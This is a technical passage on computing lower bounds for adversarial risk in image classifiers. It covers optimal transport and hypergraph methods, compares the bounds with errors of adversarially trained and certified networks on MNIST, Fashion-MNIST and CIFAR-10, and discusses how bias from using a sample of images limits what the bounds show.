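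The main theorem of García Trillos and García Trillos covers any non-negative loss that is convex in the classifier's probabilities and meets a mild condition ruling out infinite loss everywhere. With finite data, the lower bound is always the solution of a finite-dimensional convex problem. The theorem covers, for example, the quadratic loss, which is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the vector with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. This loss depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels. If the correct label has probability 1/2, the loss is 1/2 when a single wrong label has the rest and 3/8 when two wrong labels share it equally.

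For cross-entropy, one optimal classifier has the same form as the output layer of most neural networks. At each location it takes the highest guarantee for each label, as with the error rate, and divides each by their sum. Other classifiers are also optimal, even though cross-entropy is strictly convex, because outputs at locations that no data point can reach do not affect the loss.

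## Lower bounds compared with trained networks

For a finite set of images, we can compute the lowest adversarial risk any classifier could have. Comparing this bound with a trained network's error shows how much of the error is unavoidable on those images. At the perturbation budgets researchers normally use, the bound on the standard image datasets is zero or nearly zero, but trained networks still make many errors.

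### Two classes of images

Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three datasets: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They computed the transport bound for a range of Euclidean budgets and compared it with the errors that PGD caused in adversarially trained networks on the same images. Without an attack, the networks were 99.9% accurate on the first two datasets and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10.

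The networks' error under attack was above the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. The true gaps may be larger, since PGD can miss attacks that would succeed.

With a max-norm budget, the bound was almost always zero, because the attacker cannot make two images identical if even one pixel differs by more than $2\varepsilon$. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the bound stayed near zero up to a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey and the bound jumps to 1/2. On CIFAR-10, it became positive only after about 0.2. Adversarial training worked up to 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, but defences for CIFAR-10 at the time worked only up to 0.1.

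### Three and ten classes

Dai and colleagues used the conflict hypergraph to compute exact bounds for three classes with 1,000 images each, again with a Euclidean budget. They trained networks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. On the planes, birds and ships of CIFAR-10, the network's error was about 0.6 at a budget where the bound was close to zero. Always predicting the same class gives an error of 0.67, so the network had learned very little. The gap between error and bound was much larger than in the earlier two-class comparisons.

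For all ten classes and the full training sets, Dai and colleagues limited the size of the hyperedges. Computing the bound from pairs alone took about three minutes on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4. Adding triples took almost three hours, and the computation with groups of four did not finish within a day. The larger hyperedges made little difference to the bound. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 had about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting groups of four, but including them did not change the bound.

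At small budgets, the Caro–Wei upper bound was also close to these lower bounds, so randomising can gain almost nothing on these images.

Certified networks do no better in the comparison. These come with a proof, for each input counted as safe, that no attack within the budget succeeds. The best ones that Dai and colleagues found had the following errors:

| Dataset | Euclidean budget | Certified error |
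|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% |

Dai and colleagues give the bound as 0 in all four cases, although their results for three MNIST digits imply that it is slightly above 0 at a budget of 2. A certified error can be too high because a network may be safe on inputs where the proof fails, and an error measured by an attack can be too low. Both errors are far above the bound, so weak attacks or weak proofs cannot explain the whole gap.

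### Faster methods and other losses

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, compared two ways to compute the multiclass bound on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images from each of the ten classes. One was linear programming, which is exact apart from the limit on group size. The other was a version of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which adds a reward for spreading the attacker's mass over many groups. With this reward, the mass of a group has the form

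$$\pi_A=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\sum_{i\in A}g_i-1-c_A\Big]\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the reward and the $g_i$ are the dual variables of the transport problem. The algorithm repeatedly picks the class whose total mass is most wrong and adjusts its $g_i$ to correct it. A final rounding step makes all the totals exact, so the result is an attack that the attacker could carry out, and the bound is valid. It is lower than the exact bound because the reward favours spreading mass over causing errors. A smaller $\eta$ brings it closer but makes the calculation slower and less stable.

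With groups of at most three images, the worst-case computational complexity was of order $100^9$ for linear programming and $100^3$ for Sinkhorn's algorithm. Sinkhorn's algorithm could therefore handle budgets at which linear programming took too long.

They also bounded the error from leaving out large groups. Suppose there are three classes, and the best attack brings mass $m$ from each of three points to one place. The attacker could instead split the same mass into three pairs, with $m/2$ from each point in a pair. The defender can then get $3m/2$ right instead of $m$, so leaving out the triple lowers the bound by at most $m/2$. In the experiments, pairs and triples gave nearly the same bound when the bound was below 0.3. On a smaller problem with four classes of 50 images, the bound from pairs usually matched the exact one in this range.

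García Trillos and colleagues suggest using such bounds to choose a budget before starting compute-intensive training, and regard a bound of 20% as a sign that the budget is too large. This is a sensible way to rule budgets out, but a low bound does not show that a network can perform well under a given budget.

García Trillos and García Trillos computed bounds on cross-entropy for the MNIST digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with 50 images of each. As expected, these bounds were higher than the bound on the error rate. With a max-norm budget, the bounds rose in steps because the distances between images cluster around a few values. Neither of these papers compares its bounds with trained networks.

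### CIFAR-10 at the usual budget

The most common test of robustness is CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks on this test by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A copy of it on a web page by Nicholas Carlini has two networks from 2023 at the top, with 71.07% and 70.69%. *Auto-ART* (2026), from April, still describes the second as state of the art among the ten leaderboard models it tests. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had already reported about 74%, in a study of how robustness grows with network size and data. (*VanillaBench* (2026) gives only 27% to 64% for its robust CIFAR-10 networks, which suggests that it leaves out the leaders.)

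The bound at this budget is zero for cats and horses, since it became positive only after 0.2 and 8/255 is about 0.031. The results of Dai and colleagues extend this to all ten classes. An attacker who changes each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by at most 8/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx1.74 .$$

This attacker is weaker than one with a Euclidean budget of 2, for which the bound on the full training set is already 0, so the bound is 0 here too. The best networks fail on more than a quarter of the test images, and the bound accounts for none of that error. This would still be true if a newer network scored higher.

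### What a bound from a sample means

A bound of zero for the training images does not mean that the lowest possible risk on new images is zero. Let $R_n(f)$ be the adversarial risk of $f$ on $n$ randomly drawn images and $R(f)$ its risk on the whole population. For any fixed classifier, the average of $R_n(f)$ over all possible samples is $R(f)$. But the minimum over $f$ can pick a different classifier for each sample, so

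$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_f R_n(f)\big]\ \le\ \min_f\mathbb{E}\big[R_n(f)\big]=\min_f R(f).$$

The bound from a sample is therefore too low on average. This bias cannot grow as the sample gets larger, because a classifier's risk on $n+1$ images is the average of its risks on the $n+1$ subsets that leave out one image, and a single classifier has to do well on all of these subsets at once.

The bias can be very large in high dimensions. Suppose two classes have the same normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. No classifier can do better than guessing, even without an attacker. But any two sampled points are about 78 apart, so the bound computed from 50,000 points is still zero at a Euclidean budget of 30.

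Dai and colleagues computed the exact bound for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 on samples of different sizes:

| Euclidean budget | All training images | First 1,000 training images per class | Test images, about 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 3.0 | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| 4.0 | not computed | 40.8% | 39.9% |

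The full training set, with about 6,000 images per class, gives a higher bound than the two smaller samples at every budget where all three bounds are available. The bounds from the two smaller samples are closer to each other than to the bound from the full set.

Random fluctuation is easier to control than bias. Replacing one of the $n$ images changes the bound by at most $1/n$, so by McDiarmid's inequality, the bound differs from its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. For 3,000 images, the probability of a deviation of 2.5 percentage points or more is below 5%.

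A positive bound is therefore much more informative than a bound of zero. The bias only makes the bound too low, so the bound can be too high only if the sample happens to give a high result. If the roughly 18,800 training images of the digits 1, 4 and 7 are a random sample, one can be 95% confident that no classifier has an adversarial risk below about 10% on new images of these digits at a budget of 3. The bound of zero for CIFAR-10 supports no such conclusion.

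### Central limit theorems

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon described the fluctuations more precisely, for attackers who pay for distance instead of having a fixed budget. The cost must be strictly convex and must eventually grow faster than the distance itself. One example is $(d(x,x')/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$ and Euclidean distance, which approaches a fixed budget as $p$ grows. Let $V_n$ be the value of this game on a random sample of $n$ points and $V$ its value on the population. If the dual problem on the population has a unique solution $g$, then

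$$\sqrt n\,\big(V_n-\mathbb{E}[V_n]\big)\ \longrightarrow\ \mathcal N\big(0,\ \mathrm{Var}[g(x,y)]\big),$$

where $g(x,y)$ is the number that the dual solution assigns to an input $x$ with label $y$. These numbers lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 1/2. For 10,000 points, the standard error of $V_n$ is therefore at most about 0.5 percentage points.

The theorem measures the distance from $\mathbb{E}[V_n]$ rather than $V$, so it does not correct the bias. A second theorem compares the sample with the population, but only after adding the same kind of random noise to the inputs of both. The noise must have a sufficiently smooth density, and the data must not be too spread out. The limit is again a normal distribution, where $g$ is now the dual solution for the noisy population, averaged over the noise. This second theorem concerns the value of the game on noisy data,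 which may differ from $V$.

Kim and Kwon proved that $g$ is unique for two classes if both have densities with connected supports and the optimal attack leaves some mass unpaired. Uniqueness up to a constant is not enough, because the number of sampled points in each class is random, so adding a constant to $g$ for one class and subtracting it for the other can change the variance.

One example shows why a fixed budget is harder to handle. Three equally weighted points with different labels lie at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates, and the budget is 1. The attacker can move all three points to the origin, so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If the third point starts even slightly further left, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the lowest possible risk drops to 1/3.

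### Why networks fall short

Lack of data cannot explain the gaps that Bhagoji et al. and Dai et al. measured, since both groups tested the networks on training images. It probably explains part of the error on CIFAR-10 test images, though. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the two leading networks from 2023 also trained on 50 million synthetic ones.

Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated how much data the best possible learner needs when two classes have normal distributions with opposite, unknown means. Suppose there are 10,000 features with a noise level of 1, the mean of each feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1. If the means are known, the lowest possible error under attack is about 0.005%. After ten examples, the best learner has an error of about 0.13% on clean data but 49% under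 attack, because almost all its estimates of the means are smaller than 0.1 and the attacker can cancel them. The error under attack falls to about 4.6% after 100 examples and 0.02% after 1,000. A lack of data alone can therefore create a large gap between clean and attacked error, even when a nearly perfect robust classifier exists.

For general data, the guarantees are very weak. Under the same cost assumptions as in their limit theorems, Kim and Kwon bound the extra risk that a classifier optimal for the sample has on new data. In $d\ge3$ dimensions, their bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the sample size, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data. It shrinks faster if the data lie close to a set of much lower dimension, as many researchers believe images do.

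The gap may also arise because the networks in use are too small. When no two images in a sample conflict, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest sampled image makes no errors on that sample under attack. An attacked image stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and every image with a different label is farther away. A large enough network can imitate this classifier closely, so the gap on training images is not a limitation of neural networks in general. However, the classifier only memorises the sample and may do badly on new images.

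The evidence on network size is mixed. Dai and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on images of planes, birds and ships, and the larger ones had a lower error only at the smallest budget, 1. At 8/255, larger networks do much better. A ResNet-18 trained with a fast method from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 20 points below the larger networks at the top of the leaderboard, but those networks also had far more training data and computation.

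At larger budgets, the gap is most likely due to optimisation. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that training stops converging because so much of the attacked data lies near the boundary. That is plausible for MNIST, where the bound is already rising. It is less plausible for CIFAR-10, where training failed at a Euclidean budget of 1.5, because Dai and colleagues later found that no two training images conflict even at 2. Dai and colleagues also tried to make training easier by leaving out the images that even an optimal classifier cannot always get right. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 3, this raised the error on the full training set from 0.57 to 0.64.

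The bound reflects almost none of the error caused by wrong or ambiguous labels. An image that half of all people would call a cat and the other half a dog appears in the dataset once, with one label, so it doesn't conflict with any other example. If such images made up a tenth of the population, every classifier would have an error of at least 5%, but the bound from a sample could still be zero. This problem must be small on clean CIFAR-10 images, because the reference network in *VanillaBench*, trained without attacks, has an accuracy of 99.44%.

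An attack can also make a clear image ambiguous. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels. The test was small, and people are not necessarily the best possible classifiers. If the estimate is roughly right, about 10 of the network's 26 percentage points of error may be unavoidable, and better data, larger networks or better training could in principle remove the other 16.
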